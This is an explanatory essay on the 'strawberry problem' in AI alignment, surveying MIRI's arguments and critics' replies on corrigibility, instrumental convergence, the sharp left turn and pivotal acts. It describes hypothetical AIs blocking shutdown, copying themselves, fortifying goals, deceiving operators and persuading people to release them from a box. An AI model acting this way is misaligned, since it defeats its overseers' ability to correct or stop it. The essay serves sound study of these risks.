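# The strawberry problem: can a highly capable AI be given a precise, bounded, low-impact task?

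## The task and what each part of it demands

The strawberry problem is a thought experiment in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their builders or users intend. The problem is whether anyone could build a very capable AI that would put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to the cellular but not the molecular level, and then do nothing else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and his colleagues there came up with the example. They think it contains most of what makes alignment hard, while their critics think it is a strange and possibly misleading test. It is unrelated to the puzzle of counting the letter r in "strawberry", which language models used to get wrong.

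### The basic terms

Goethe's ballad *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, which many people know from the Mickey Mouse version in Disney's *Fantasia*, helps introduce the vocabulary. An apprentice, alone in the house, enchants a broom to fetch water for a bath. The bath fills, but the broom keeps fetching water, and the apprentice has forgotten the word that stops it. He splits the broom with an axe, but both halves get up and fetch water, and the house floods until the master comes home.

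Suppose the broom acts on a *utility function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number, its utility, so that an agent can rank plans by their expected utility. The broom's utility is 1 if the bath is full and 0 if it isn't, so flooding the floor doesn't lower it. The flood is a *side effect*, a change to the world that the task did not call for. A *maximiser* is an agent that picks the plan with the highest expected utility, however small the gain over the next best. A maximising broom would keep carrying buckets as long as each one made it even slightly more likely that the bath was full.

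The same arithmetic applies to the strawberry task. Suppose an AI has a utility of 1 if the strawberries end up on the plate and 0 otherwise, and it can choose between two plans. The short plan makes the strawberries and stops, with a 0.99 chance of success. The guarded plan also copies the AI, blocks shutdown and fortifies the plate, with a 0.9999 chance of success. Each plan's expected utility equals its chance of success, so a maximiser chooses the guarded plan to gain an extra 0.0099.

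Copying itself and blocking shutdown would help an AI achieve almost any goal. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, are useful for very different goals. In MIRI's transcript *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), Yudkowsky illustrates it with an alien machine of unknown purpose. Its builders might want to make paperclips or giant diamonds, or to put out all the stars or keep them burning, but in every case they would want to use energy efficiently. A visitor who finds superconductors inside can therefore guess that something intelligent designed the machine, without knowing its purpose. In the ballad, the second broom exists only because the apprentice splits the first with an axe. A cleverer broom could work out that two brooms fill a bath more reliably than one, and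 could foresee that someone might try to stop it.

The apprentice also cannot call the broom off. *Corrigibility* means not resisting correction or shutdown by the people responsible for the AI. LessWrong's topic page *Corrigibility* (2025) adds that a corrigible agent permits such corrections despite instrumentally convergent reasoning against doing so. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) calls a goal corrigible if it gives the AI no incentive to avoid proper goal updates or shutdown. An AI that has let people correct it so far may still fail Hudson's definition, because its goal could reward resistance.

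Unlike the brooms, the agent in the strawberry problem is intelligent. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means an AI that can learn and act across most domains as well as people can, or better. In the same podcast, Yudkowsky illustrates generality by saying that bees build hives and beavers build dams, while a human can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure. Researchers set different thresholds for AGI. A survey, *What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), sets it at a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist, who can prioritise, plan and perform useful experiments. The strawberry task would require roughly that level of ability.

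### How the wording changed

Strawberries entered the discussion in 2016, when Arbital, a website for which Yudkowsky wrote many entries on alignment, used "give me a strawberry" as a simple example of a goal. The difficulty was showing the AI what the user wants, which is a real, edible strawberry. The AI has to learn this from, say, a few strawberries in front of a webcam, without concluding that a plastic or poisonous one would also do. The puzzle explicitly excluded side effects, so mugging somebody for the strawberry would be a failure at a different problem. The setting already resembles the later problem, though. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* describes an AGI that carries out short-term goals its users choose, each of which can be achieved once and for all with limited space, time and effort. Such a goal is a *bounded task*.

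The requirement that the strawberries' cells match appears in *Yudkowsky on AGI ethics*, an October 2017 post by Rob Bensinger, another member of MIRI's staff. Yudkowsky had written that "ethical" discussion of AI would mostly distract people from the technical issues that decide whether things go well. Bensinger explained the background to this view and restated it as the question of how to get an AI to do a small, concrete job that takes enormous intelligence, without weird or disruptive results. His example was "building two strawberries that are completely identical at the cellular level".

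Bensinger worded that question, though later writers often quote it as Yudkowsky's. The post refers to Yudkowsky in the third person and sets off his text as quotation, while the strawberry sentence is a paraphrase outside those quotations. The idea may well have been Yudkowsky's.

He gave his own version in February 2018, on the podcast of the writer Sam Harris. According to MIRI's transcript, he said that almost all of the difficulty of alignment lies in getting an AI to "make two strawberries identical down to the cellular (but not molecular) level". A little later he added that the AI should put them on a plate and not destroy the universe. He estimated that achieving this would be 90% of the work, if not 99%. He said he sometimes put the point this way, so he had presumably used the example before.

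In another wording, which some people treat as the official one, the AI must place the strawberries "onto this particular plate here". Bensinger used it around the start of June 2022, in the discussion under Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022). He wanted to distinguish "strawberry alignment", the ability to have an AGI carry out a task like this safely and reliably, from the far more ambitious project of having one carry out humanity's considered wishes. He put the instruction in quotation marks, which suggests it was already in use, but it is unclear where it first appeared.

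About two weeks later, Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, gave the version with the strictest ending. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he has the AI place the two strawberries on a plate "and then do nothing else".

The strawberry-making part of the task hardly changes between 2017 and 2022, but the limit on what else the AI may do changes a good deal. Suppose an AI makes the strawberries, then tidies the laboratory and writes up its methods for the staff. It passes the podcast version because it hasn't destroyed the universe. It passes Bensinger's 2017 version too, since it has probably done nothing weird or disruptive. It fails Soares's version if that version is read literally. People who disagree about how hard the strawberry problem is may have different limits in mind.

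### Capability, direction and stopping

Soares uses the task to combine two challenges that he considers central to alignment: directing a capable AGI towards an objective of its developers' choosing, and ensuring that it is low-impact, conservative, shutdownable and otherwise corrigible. He identifies three demands in the wording. Copying a strawberry at the level of cells requires a capable AI. Producing strawberries rather than something else shows that the developers can direct it. Doing nothing else afterwards indicates that the AI is corrigible, or else "really well aligned to a delicate human intuitive notion of inaction".

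Each of the three requirements is easy to meet alone. A computer that is switched off has no side effects, for example, and a photocopier does what its user directs. Meeting all three in one system is harder, because a system capable enough to make the strawberries is also capable enough to carry out a plan that includes guarding them.

Weak systems can't do the task because the strawberries must match at the cellular level. Matching only their genes would be far too easy, since strawberry plants clone themselves through runners and any gardener can pick two berries with the same genome. Those berries will still differ in the number and arrangement of their cells. To make millions of cells match, Yudkowsky says in the podcast, the AI would have to invent its own quite sophisticated biotechnology. A household chore such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen would test much less. A far less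 capable robot could do it, and a person could watch every step or steer the robot by remote control.

The task asks for matching cells rather than matching molecules because Yudkowsky wants something that is "very clearly something that's physically possible". Molecules in wet tissue at room temperature move constantly, so two strawberries that matched molecule for molecule would stop matching almost at once. An AI that failed at this might have failed because of physics, and nobody would learn anything about alignment from the failure. The cellular standard avoids this problem but is somewhat vague. None of the wordings specifies how close the match must be, or whether it covers each cell's size and shape as well as its type and position. Soares also speaks of *duplicating* a strawberry, which is slightly different from making two that match. To duplicate a strawberry, somebody has to measure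 the original cell by cell, whereas a matching pair could be grown side by side under the same controls.

The goal is so odd because of the demand for direction. If an AI cured a disease, its developers might have directed it to do that, or it might have picked up a goal of its own that happened to lead to the same result. Hardly any goal would lead by chance to two strawberries with matching cells, so an AI that produced them would almost certainly have done so because someone managed to direct it to.

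The goal is also deliberately trivial in moral terms. Yudkowsky remarks that it doesn't sound like a trolley problem or raise deep issues of human flourishing. He uses "alignment" for narrow aims, such as getting an AI to cure Alzheimer's disease without destroying the rest of the world, and for much more ambitious ones, such as getting it to bring about a happy intergalactic civilisation. All of them require the AI to do what was intended, and the strawberry task isolates that requirement. Soares makes the same distinction, and writes that working out how to aim an AGI at all looks harder to him than working out where to aim it. *Yudkowsky on AGI ethics* goes further and says that developers who need a full understanding of meta-ethics, the theory of what moral claims are, before their strawberry-maker is safe have made a catastrophic design mistake and should start again.

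The goal itself has no moral content, but the restraint on how the AI reaches it adds a little. Bensinger grants in the same post that the system must not do anything severely unethical while it builds the strawberries. An AI that seized a greenhouse at gunpoint would fail, and to avoid such acts it needs some grasp of what people object to. People disagree about how much moral content this restraint adds.

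Soares's inference is loosest when it comes to stopping, and his wording allows for that. An AI that stops when it finishes has shown that it can stop of its own accord, but not that it would obey an order to stop, since no one has given one. To test for corrigibility in the full sense, someone would have to try to switch the AI off partway through the task. An AI that resisted would at least break the "nothing else" clause, since fighting its operators is not part of making strawberries. But a test run in which no one tries to switch the AI off can't reveal whether it would resist.

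*Corrigibility* mentions a stronger, more helpful form of corrigibility in which the AI would rebuild its shutdown button if something destroyed it. This form fits the task rather badly, because repairing a button is plainly not part of the strawberry task. The topic page leaves it out of the primary specification for a different reason: people may not want an AI actively trying to help them shut it down.

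### What "nothing else" can mean

Taken literally, "nothing else" is impossible, because anything the AI does moves atoms that are not part of a strawberry. The atoms of the strawberries have to come from somewhere. Even if the AI does all its research in simulation, its computers draw power and give off heat. At some point it must also run a machine that assembles DNA or grows tissue.

People who defend the problem have a looser requirement in mind. The AI may use whatever its operators have given it, but it must not have a large direct impact on the wider world or deliberately steer the world into a different state. Its operators could stock a room, or a football stadium if a room is too small, with equipment and raw materials, and the AI could use all of it, even if that left the stadium full of waste heat and spent chemicals. The AI may not buy up the world's supply of laboratory equipment,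 because that effect would be large and direct. It also may not persuade a government to put soldiers around the stadium, because that effect, though indirect, would be deliberate. If a biologist later studied the fruit, worked out how the AI made it and founded an industry, the consequences might be enormous, but on this reading they would not count against the AI unless it had planned them.

This reading is sensible and removes the objection that the task is impossible, but it makes success harder to check. If the industry appears, outside observers see the same biologist and the same factories whether or not the AI intended them, so they would have to know what the AI intended to judge whether it had passed.

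The wordings also don't specify when the strawberries have to match or how long they must stay on the plate. This matters because strawberries rot, and two that match on Monday will differ by Tuesday as their cells die at different rates. A utility function that rewards matching strawberries on the plate at every later time would keep the AI preserving them indefinitely. One that rewards them only at a single moment, say noon on Monday, still gives the AI strong reason to guard the fruit until then, though none afterward.

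## The case that two strawberries contain most of the alignment problem

Yudkowsky's estimate that the strawberry task is 90% of the work of alignment, "if not 99%", rests on two difficulties. Even an AI that had the goal of putting two strawberries on a plate might pursue it far too hard. Worse, nobody knows how to give a very capable AI that goal, or any other goal they choose. In MIRI's transcript of the Harris podcast, Yudkowsky describes the ways an AI might overdo the task and calls them "just the tip of the iceberg".

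### Where the extra 0.0099 comes from

The short plan fails once in every hundred tries and the guarded plan once in every ten thousand. To see where the improvement comes from, suppose the short plan is run 10,000 times and fails 100 times. In 40 of those failures, say, the AI's computer breaks down before the strawberries are ready. In 35, someone switches the AI off partway through, perhaps to save electricity. In the other 25, something happens to the strawberries on the plate, usually a technician eating them.

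Copies of the AI on other computers would continue the task after a breakdown, which would prevent the 40 failures caused by breakdowns. Blocking shutdown would prevent the 35 caused by shutdown. A fortress around the plate would keep out the technician but not an earthquake, so it would prevent 24 of the remaining 25. Together, these measures would turn 99 failures in 10,000 attempts into successes, raising the probability of success by 0.0099.

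Only the chance of success counts towards a plan's expected utility, so the AI has reason to do anything that raises it, however much that harms other people. Nor would the AI stop at the guarded plan. If a second wall halved the remaining failures, a maximiser would build it to raise the chance of success by 0.00005. In Yudkowsky's own list, the AI goes beyond making copies and builds other superintelligences, which could help with the biotechnology and serve as backups.

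A graduate student with the same assignment would accept the 1% risk of failure. She wants to go home, keep her job and stay on good terms with the technician, and these matter more to her than raising the chance of success by 0.0099. The AI's utility function includes none of these concerns. Its designers could subtract a penalty c from the guarded plan's utility, and the AI would then choose the short plan whenever 0.9999 − c is less than 0.99, which means whenever c is more than 0.0099. A small penalty is therefore enough, but the designers would have to anticipate this guard and every other guard the AI might invent, and set a penalty for each. Researchers have proposed general impact penalties, and AIs that settle for a good enough plan, partly to avoid having to list every guard.

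An AI that treated harm as infinitely bad would never produce the strawberries, because tiny probabilities of harm would still determine everything it did. The robots in Isaac Asimov's stories must never harm a human, or allow one to come to harm through inaction, and this law outranks their duty to obey orders. Yudkowsky points out that a robot that followed these laws as written would never get round to obeying anyone, because there is always some tiny probability that a person will come to harm in the meantime.

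An AI that expected its operators to object to the guarded plan could pretend to be following the short one, so they might not realize it was building a fortress in time to unplug it. When Harris discussed shutdown with Yudkowsky, he cited the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who had said he would unplug a misbehaving AI or shoot it. Yudkowsky answered that Tyson should imagine himself in the box, with someone less clever pointing the gun. In that position, Tyson wouldn't announce his plans. An AI could deceive its operators without any innate love of deception, just as a conman who only wants money deceives people because it works.

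Yudkowsky also described an experiment with two people on a mailing list who were sure that no AI could talk them into letting it out of a box. He played the AI in a text chat and promised them $10 and $20 if he failed. Both let him out, and he has never said how. He has written that he later ran three more experiments for much larger sums, winning one and losing two. This is thin evidence about superintelligence, since the experiments were few and nobody else can examine the conversations, but it does show that people can be confident they would refuse and be wrong.

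### A real strawberry, a safe plan and few side effects

The calculation assumes that the AI knows what a strawberry is. If it harmlessly delivers two pieces of painted plastic, its developers failed to convey the concept. If it robs a fruit-breeding station and delivers real strawberries, it understood the goal but chose an unacceptable way to reach it. If it engineers a microbe to arrange the cells, and the microbe escapes down the drain and kills the neighbours' fruit trees, the dead trees are a side effect, because the plan didn't need them. Conveying the concept, choosing a safe plan and limiting side effects are separate problems, and success at one is little evidence of success at the others. The guarded plan is mainly a failure to choose a safe plan, since blocking shutdown is one of its steps.

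Conveying the concept is harder than it sounds. If the users hold up strawberries in front of a webcam, the AI receives only pixels. The users mean the fruit that causes the image, but the examples fit other concepts just as well, such as anything that looks like a strawberry to a camera, or whatever makes the person at the keyboard press "yes". Adding plastic strawberries with the label "no" rules out plastic, but not a fake that is good enough to fool the users, because they would label it "yes" themselves. In the cellular version of the task, they would need to examine each example under a microscope to label it correctly.

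Language models make this job look much easier than it did in 2016, since they can already discuss strawberries, plastic fruit and food poisoning at length. But an AI can understand a concept well without having it as a goal. Yudkowsky makes the same point about morality, arguing that an AI could know everything about what is good and still keep making paperclips.

### Getting any chosen goal into the AI

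The paperclips come from an older thought experiment, which as far as Yudkowsky knows is his own. In the popular version, which he considers a distortion, an AI in charge of a paperclip factory pursues its owners' goal too hard and turns the universe into paperclips. In his original version, nobody asks for paperclips. An AI ends up with a more or less random goal, and the best way to satisfy it is to make tiny molecular shapes that happen to look like paperclips. He thinks the people who build the first AGI will be too sensible to give it an order as foolish as the factory owners', but won't know how to make it keep to a sensible one.

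The same thing could happen with strawberries. The developers score the AI on the strawberries it makes in training and adjust it until it scores well. The resulting AI might want something else, and have made strawberries because doing so served that goal during training. Copies and freedom from shutdown would help with that other goal too, so the guards from the guarded plan would reappear, perhaps without the strawberries.

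Yudkowsky mainly uses human evolution to illustrate why training would miss like this. Developers train neural networks mostly by *gradient descent*, which means measuring how badly the network does and nudging its internal numbers, or weights, in whatever direction improves the score. Natural selection also improves organisms by a score, *inclusive genetic fitness*, which is roughly the number of copies of its genes that an organism gets into later generations, counting those it helps relatives pass on. Yet people have, in Yudkowsky's words, "hundreds of different little goals" instead of fitness as a goal.

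Soares explains how this came about. Our ape ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. They couldn't have done either for the sake of their genes, because they couldn't reason about genes. Humans eventually could, but they didn't start eating and having sex to pass on their genes, and they invented condoms.

This leads Soares to his central claim, that an AI's capabilities will generalise further than its alignment. He imagines a company, OpenMind, that trains AIs in video games and simulations. The AIs follow objectives that the staff describe in English, and they let certain characters remove them from a game as practice for shutdown. They learn not to strip-mine in *Minecraft* and answer questions about moral dilemmas correctly. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then one system becomes general enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology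 without specific training in them, and it starts to avoid shutdown and to deceive the staff when that is useful. Soares calls this transition a "sharp left turn". He says it doesn't require an AI to rewrite itself, since humans far surpassed chimpanzees without knowing how to redesign their own brains.

His explanation is that accurate thinking is useful for almost any goal, so very different kinds of training all push an AI towards the same skills. Nothing similar pushes it towards the goal its developers had in mind. Yudkowsky's version, which Steven Byrnes (2025) quotes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, is that "reality hits back" at wrong beliefs but not at wrong goals. If the AI has a false belief about how strawberry cells divide, its experiments fail and it learns better. But if it wants approval from the people who asked for strawberries, rather than the strawberries themselves,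 no experiment will correct that goal.

This asymmetry would hold even if the analogy with evolution were worthless. But developers can also correct behaviour they don't like whenever they see it, so the problem is confined to goals that lead to the same behaviour in training and different behaviour later. Developers can't simply inspect a model to check its goals. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, engineers understand the link between a model's weights and its behaviour even less well than biologists understand the link between DNA and behaviour.

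Soares's prediction is hard to test. He says good answers to moral questions would be weak evidence against it, because he expects an AI to give them before the sharp left turn. He admits that people have already seen most of the warning signs he expects, so anyone who doubts him now will probably keep doubting until it is too late. He says a real technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so might AIs that passed certain thresholds of ability, which he doesn't specify, without a sharp left turn.

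### Whether evolution is a good guide

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the analogy. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die, and natural selection keeps only small genetic changes. Humans began teaching each other, so knowledge accumulated over generations and their abilities grew rapidly. Pope argues that this jump happened because so much learning had previously been lost, and that developers shouldn't expect a similar jump in AI because training doesn't lose learning in that way.

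His second objection bears more directly on goals. Natural selection shaped genes, which build a brain that learns and give it some rewards, such as the pleasure of sweetness. It never adjusted the connections in anyone's brain, whereas gradient descent directly adjusts an AI's weights, which correspond to those connections. Early humans also had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't have rewarded them for caring about it, but an AI will certainly have a concept of strawberries. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, likewise objects that evolution specified brains that learn, and that people's values also depend on their upbringing.

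This changes the lesson of ice cream, a favourite example of Yudkowsky's. Ice cream didn't exist when human tastes evolved, and people prefer it to the foods that did. To Yudkowsky this shows how a trained mind can surprise its trainer in new surroundings. Pope replies that people who love ice cream have eaten it, enjoyed it and learned to want more. In his view, a developer who doesn't want an AI to acquire such a taste should avoid rewarding it for the equivalent of eating ice cream. He grants that this isn't easy, since developers often use reward systems that were themselves trained and whose exact workings they don't know.

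Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor match for AI training, but he thinks a better comparison is still worrying. He imagines a demigod, Ev, who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. Ev corresponds to the AI's developers and a human life to the AI's training, so Pope's objection about genes no longer applies. Ev gives humans brains that learn, an aversion to injury and a taste for sugar. She tests them in the Africa of the time, makes some adjustments and leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds behavior she didn't foresee, even though she designed every one of their drives. People are taking Ozempic to suppress the hunger she gave them, using hormonal birth control, and satisfying their urge to explore by playing video games indoors.

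People don't care about fitness for its own sake either, Byrnes says, or they would be bidding their life savings to become sperm donors. He cites Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace as arguing that Ev should still be quite pleased. In his summary of their case, most countries have fewer than the 2.1 births per woman needed to replace the population, but humans haven't died out, most of them still want children, and their descendants may spread through the universe. Byrnes answers that Ev is fictional, so her opinion depends on what the reader decides she wanted. The strawberry task is stricter. An AI that turned to other projects but still produced a fair number of strawberries would succeed by Cannell's standard but fail the task completely.

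Ev is also away for 100,000 years, whereas developers can watch an AI, test it and correct it. Paul Christiano, who has often debated these questions with Yudkowsky, prefers to compare training with selective breeding. He thinks that if careful people had been breeding humans for friendliness all along, the method would plausibly keep working far beyond present human abilities. Byrnes is less hopeful, because an AI that can generate ideas, judge them and build on the good ones will keep encountering situations that nobody has tested it in, and people may not be able to keep up.

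There is even a case that alignment generalises further than capabilities, which Byrnes attributes to Pope and to Beren Millidge, another AI researcher. People usually find it easier to say what they want than to work out how to get it. Byrnes, for example, doesn't know how to make a super-plague, but he already opposes making one. Likewise, people can tell an AI not to build a fortress around two strawberries with matching cells, even though no one can make such strawberries today. An AI that had learned such preferences could apply them to technologies that don't exist yet. That would settle the matter if the AI were firmly motivated to respect the preferences, but Soares claims that this motivation breaks down.

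Yudkowsky and Soares kept the evolution analogy when they restated their case in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Chapter 4 is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For" (online *Resources for Chapter 4*). One of their examples is sucralose, which people invented to satisfy a taste for sugar without the energy that made the taste useful. When the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked Soares that year why helpful chatbots shouldn't give people hope, he again used human evolution in his answer. The philosopher Will MacAskill has replied that the analogy is fine for showing that training may not give you what you trained for, but bad for showing how hard alignment is. That seems right, because one case of a mind that doesn't share its trainer's aim proves that such minds are possible but doesn't show how often training would produce them. Yudkowsky's 90% depends on their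 being the usual result.

### Whether good science requires pursuing goals

So far the argument has assumed that an AI capable of making the strawberries would pursue goals persistently enough to be dangerous. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, questioned this in a written debate with Yudkowsky in September 2021. He thought an AI could understand the world much better than people do while being much less inclined to act on it. Humans had to act all day to survive, he said, whereas developers could train an AI mainly to answer questions.

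Yudkowsky replied that nobody can build a system that drives red cars very well but is unable to drive blue ones, because the two skills have too much in common. He thinks that doing science and taking over the world also have a lot in common, since both involve searching for actions that will lead to a particular result. The comparison is persuasive about ability, but it doesn't show that an AI would want to use the ability. Yudkowsky himself allows that one can ask for a system that is able to drive blue cars but refuses to. To show that the AI would be dangerous, he still needs the argument that training can't control what it wants.

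He conceded that an AI might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach by combining a vast memory for shallow patterns with a deep search, and he thought such a system could plausibly be superhuman at formal proofs without being an agent. A computer can check a formal proof, and the theorem needn't be about anything on Earth. He considered science more dangerous because it requires hypotheses about the real world, and usually experiments. To design an experiment, the AI has to search for a set-up that will have particular effects, which is already planning. He placed an AI that only analysed data from a particle collider, with no influence on the collider, somewhere between the two.

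The strawberry task falls at the dangerous end of this range. No existing dataset shows how to match the cells of two strawberries, so an AI would probably have to run experiments and change its approach when they fail. Ngo's safer AI might be very useful but still unable to do the task.

Ngo answered that an AI can have a little of this ability without having a lot. He imagined one that does excellent experiments over a few hours or days but forgets what it is doing if it runs for a month, because nobody trained it to keep track for that long. Yudkowsky accepted that limiting an AI's memory was a sensible precaution, but he didn't think it was reliable. He recalled that Transformer-XL, a language model trained on stretches of about 380 tokens, or pieces of text, turned out to handle about 4,000. An AI trained on tasks lasting a few days might similarly manage a month.

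In 2022 Ngo put his question to Soares through an analogy. Matter and energy are equivalent, he wrote, so someone before the industrial revolution might have predicted that people with enormous amounts of energy would soon be creating enormous amounts of matter. The prediction would have been wrong despite the correct physics, because making even a little matter takes a huge amount of energy. Scientific reasoning and the pursuit of goals might be related in the same way, with superhuman science arriving long before dangerous persistence. For Yudkowsky's position to hold, there must be a reason why the two would arrive at about the same time. In the 2021 debate he said that he had not had much luck explaining what they have in common, and that not knowing this would predictably bias Ngo's estimates. Ngo replied that ignorance can cause the opposite bias, since people tend to lump abilities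 together until they know how each one works.

*Resources for Chapter 3*, an online supplement to the 2025 book, says an AI "wants" something if it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting as circumstances change, whether or not it has feelings. It also says that building AIs that can do sufficiently impressive things will tend to produce such wanting. Under that definition, Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right that the strawberry task requires wanting, because an AI that gave up at the first failed experiment would never finish. But an AI could steer persistently towards two strawberries and have no interest in anything afterwards. Ngo's doubt is then about how far the persistence would spread beyond the task.

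### What the other 10% would be

Yudkowsky gave his figure in conversation, without a calculation. If an AI could make the strawberries safely, the remaining work would be to choose a better goal for it, such as a happy future for everyone. Much of that work would also be technical. Soares thinks that any attempt to write out by hand what is good would fail, and that people should instead specify a process for finding out what humans value. The moral questions that come up in most discussions of AI would take up only part of the last 10% or 1%.

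The percentage makes sense only if everything that makes the strawberry task hard is also part of the larger job. Learning to direct an AI is clearly part of both. It is less clear that a future full of happy people requires an AI that can do one thing and then nothing else. If it doesn't, the strawberry task could take more work than the larger job.

The figure also doesn't measure how much work there is in total. Soares complains that people think he believes alignment is extraordinarily difficult technically, which he calls "flatly false". He sees it as a normal scientific problem that almost nobody is working on. He also thinks it's silly to look for provable guarantees, and follows Yudkowsky in calling an AGI safe if it has less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Lawfare's more cautious review of the 2025 book lists the difficulty of alignment among the questions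 that the book doesn't settle and perhaps can't.

Yudkowsky told Harris that a textbook from sixty years in the future might contain a fairly simple solution. He worries about how long it would take to find one without the textbook. He said that if a careful AI takes two years longer to build than a careless one, somebody will switch on the careless one first.

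## The case for a bounded task before human values

MIRI's researchers also used the strawberry task as a guide to what people should do with the first AGI. They wanted it to carry out a different bounded task of about the same difficulty. The more obvious plan is to give an AGI good values and let it act on them. Yudkowsky proposed a version of this called *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), in which an AI would do what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. He came to think that CEV was far too ambitious for a first attempt.

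### Choosing the least dangerous thinking

Yudkowsky (2017) argues in *Minimality principle* that any extra power people build into the first AGI makes it a little more dangerous. He concludes that it should carry out the least dangerous plan that would stop the next AGIs from destroying the world six months later.

Yudkowsky judges a plan by the thinking it requires from the AI, which can give a different answer from judging it by its physical steps. For example, an AGI might be able to hold back its rivals either by persuading the world's parliaments to ban them or by designing a microscopic machine. Persuasion would require the AI to be extremely good at predicting and influencing people, including its own supervisors, whereas the machine might need only chemistry and engineering. By Yudkowsky's standard, the machine could be the safer choice, even though persuasion looks tamer because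 nothing can escape from a laboratory.

Yudkowsky applies the same standard to the AI's internal reasoning. He considers the thought "how can I achieve this using strategies from every possible field?" dangerous. In the strawberry example, the short plan needs only plant biology and laboratory work. The guarded plan also needs knowledge about computer networks, so that the AI can copy itself, and about the people who might switch it off. An AI that looked for strategies only within biology would probably never think of the guarded plan. Yudkowsky accepts that some problems need the wider search, but he wants the AI to search this way rarely and only with permission, and its operators to check the results.

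Bensinger relies on this principle in *Yudkowsky on AGI ethics* when warning against a strawberry-maker that depends on meta-ethics. An AI doing the bare minimum should avoid any strategy that requires significant moral reasoning.

One critic objected to including world-saving in the minimum, arguing that the first AGI should simply be aligned and as harmless as possible, because people could learn from it how to build a stronger one. Yudkowsky answers proposals like this in his June 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. He writes that a sponge is also very safe, but building one doesn't stop a careless company from destroying the world six months later.

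### Bensinger's argument for strawberries first

In 2022, Bensinger distinguished strawberry alignment from CEV alignment to explain why researchers should work on strawberry alignment first. His argument starts with the *acute risk period*, the time when somebody could destroy the world as soon as they worked out how to build AGI. Yudkowsky had estimated that, in the best case, only a few groups would have AGI for between three months and two years. After that, too many people would have it for all of them to be careful. A group that aligned its own AGI would gain little if somebody else built an unaligned one a few months later.

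Someone therefore has to use the first AGI to carry out a *pivotal act*, a large action that prevents others from causing a catastrophe with theirs. Yudkowsky's usual example is releasing tiny self-replicating machines that melt every GPU, the type of chip most AI runs on. He says he wouldn't actually do this. He chose the example because it requires slightly more power than a real pivotal act would, and because he can truthfully tell anyone who is appalled that he isn't planning it. He also says every pivotal act he knows of is politically unthinkable.

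Bensinger doesn't think CEV could be ready in time. He expects it to take decades of experience with working AGIs and a much better understanding of how human brains represent morality. A pivotal act, by contrast, is mainly a feat of engineering. Like the strawberry task, it requires superhuman ability but relatively few human values, and Bensinger thinks the two are similar in difficulty and kind.

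If the pivotal act succeeded, a stable period would follow in which nobody could destroy the world with AGI, and people could work on values for as long as they needed. Bensinger suspects the work might take only a few years if very fast simulations of human brains did much of the thinking. People would have the option of waiting, but they could go ahead with CEV at once if it turned out to be easy.

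He thought that if people knew how to do strawberry alignment, humanity would have "double-digit odds of surviving and flourishing". That could mean as little as 10%, since somebody would still have to build the AGI and use it well. He also conceded that strawberry alignment would probably be more brittle than CEV alignment, because its safety would depend on choosing exactly the right tasks and procedures.

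The weakest step in the argument is the comparison between a pivotal act and the strawberries. An AI could make strawberries in a closed room, while machines that melt GPUs would have to work all over the world, among people trying to protect their computers. Yudkowsky says melting GPUs would take far more alignment work than a well-chosen pivotal act. A pivotal act also needs a large impact, which the strawberry task rules out. Passing the strawberry test would be much more reassuring if the AI's part in the pivotal act could also be done in a closed room.

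Bensinger has suggested having the AI build one machine inside a small volume of space, say five cubic feet, and think about nothing outside it. The machine might be a tiny factory, a brain scanner or better computing hardware, which people would then use. Such an AI wouldn't build a cleverer successor elsewhere or hide its waste products from its operators, because it would never think about successors or operators. He would also limit its intelligence, so that most of its reasoning would be no better than an ordinary Google engineer's, with rare, short bursts at the level of the mathematician John von Neumann.

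Another participant objected that an AI working very hard on one small volume could still do enormous damage outside it, for example by releasing as much heat as a nuclear weapon. Bensinger agreed that this would be frightening if the AI were as intelligent as physics allows. But he thought that with a much weaker AI, people could watch for toxic waste and other side effects, and could put the whole apparatus in Antarctica. He had a hunch that being able to restrict an AI's thoughts like this would get people at least 80% of the way to saving the world, though he didn't know what research would make it possible.

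### How low the bar is

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he would accept an AGI that carried out a pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Soares uses the same standard. Yudkowsky accepts this much risk because he thinks nearly all the difficulty is in getting from near-certain extinction to a real chance that anyone survives. He thinks people who managed that could probably get the risk below 5% with only slightly more effort.

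This is a much weaker requirement than "do nothing else". An AI that performed its pivotal task and then took over a few laboratories without hurting anyone would easily meet it but would fail the strawberry task. Alex Turner has therefore suggested that the strawberry task may be harder than what survival requires.

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone would meet even the low bar. He describes two approaches to alignment and thinks both would fail. The first is to build an AI that wants exactly what humanity would want on reflection, so that nobody needs to stop it. He thinks human values are too complicated to teach correctly on the first try. The second is to build an AI that is corrigible but doesn't share all our values. He compares this to training a system in arithmetic and then getting it to answer 555 for 222 + 222 as an exception. It might give that answer in training, but he expects the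 exception to fail on new problems, because everything else the system has learned contradicts it.

He considers the corrigible AI the less hopeless of the two, and recommended the bounded task only for that reason. In the 2022 discussion with Bensinger, he said that the people building AGI wouldn't manage strawberry alignment either, but that CEV was a luxury there was no room for at all.

### Porter's case for going straight to values

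Mitchell Porter, who was on the other side of that discussion, wanted researchers to work out the theory of CEV before anyone built AGI and publish it widely, so that whoever built AGI first would already know what to do. He thought a philosophical scheme by June Ku was a promising start and that AI could help complete the theory. He also expected AGI very soon, so he thought people would work out CEV fairly quickly or not at all.

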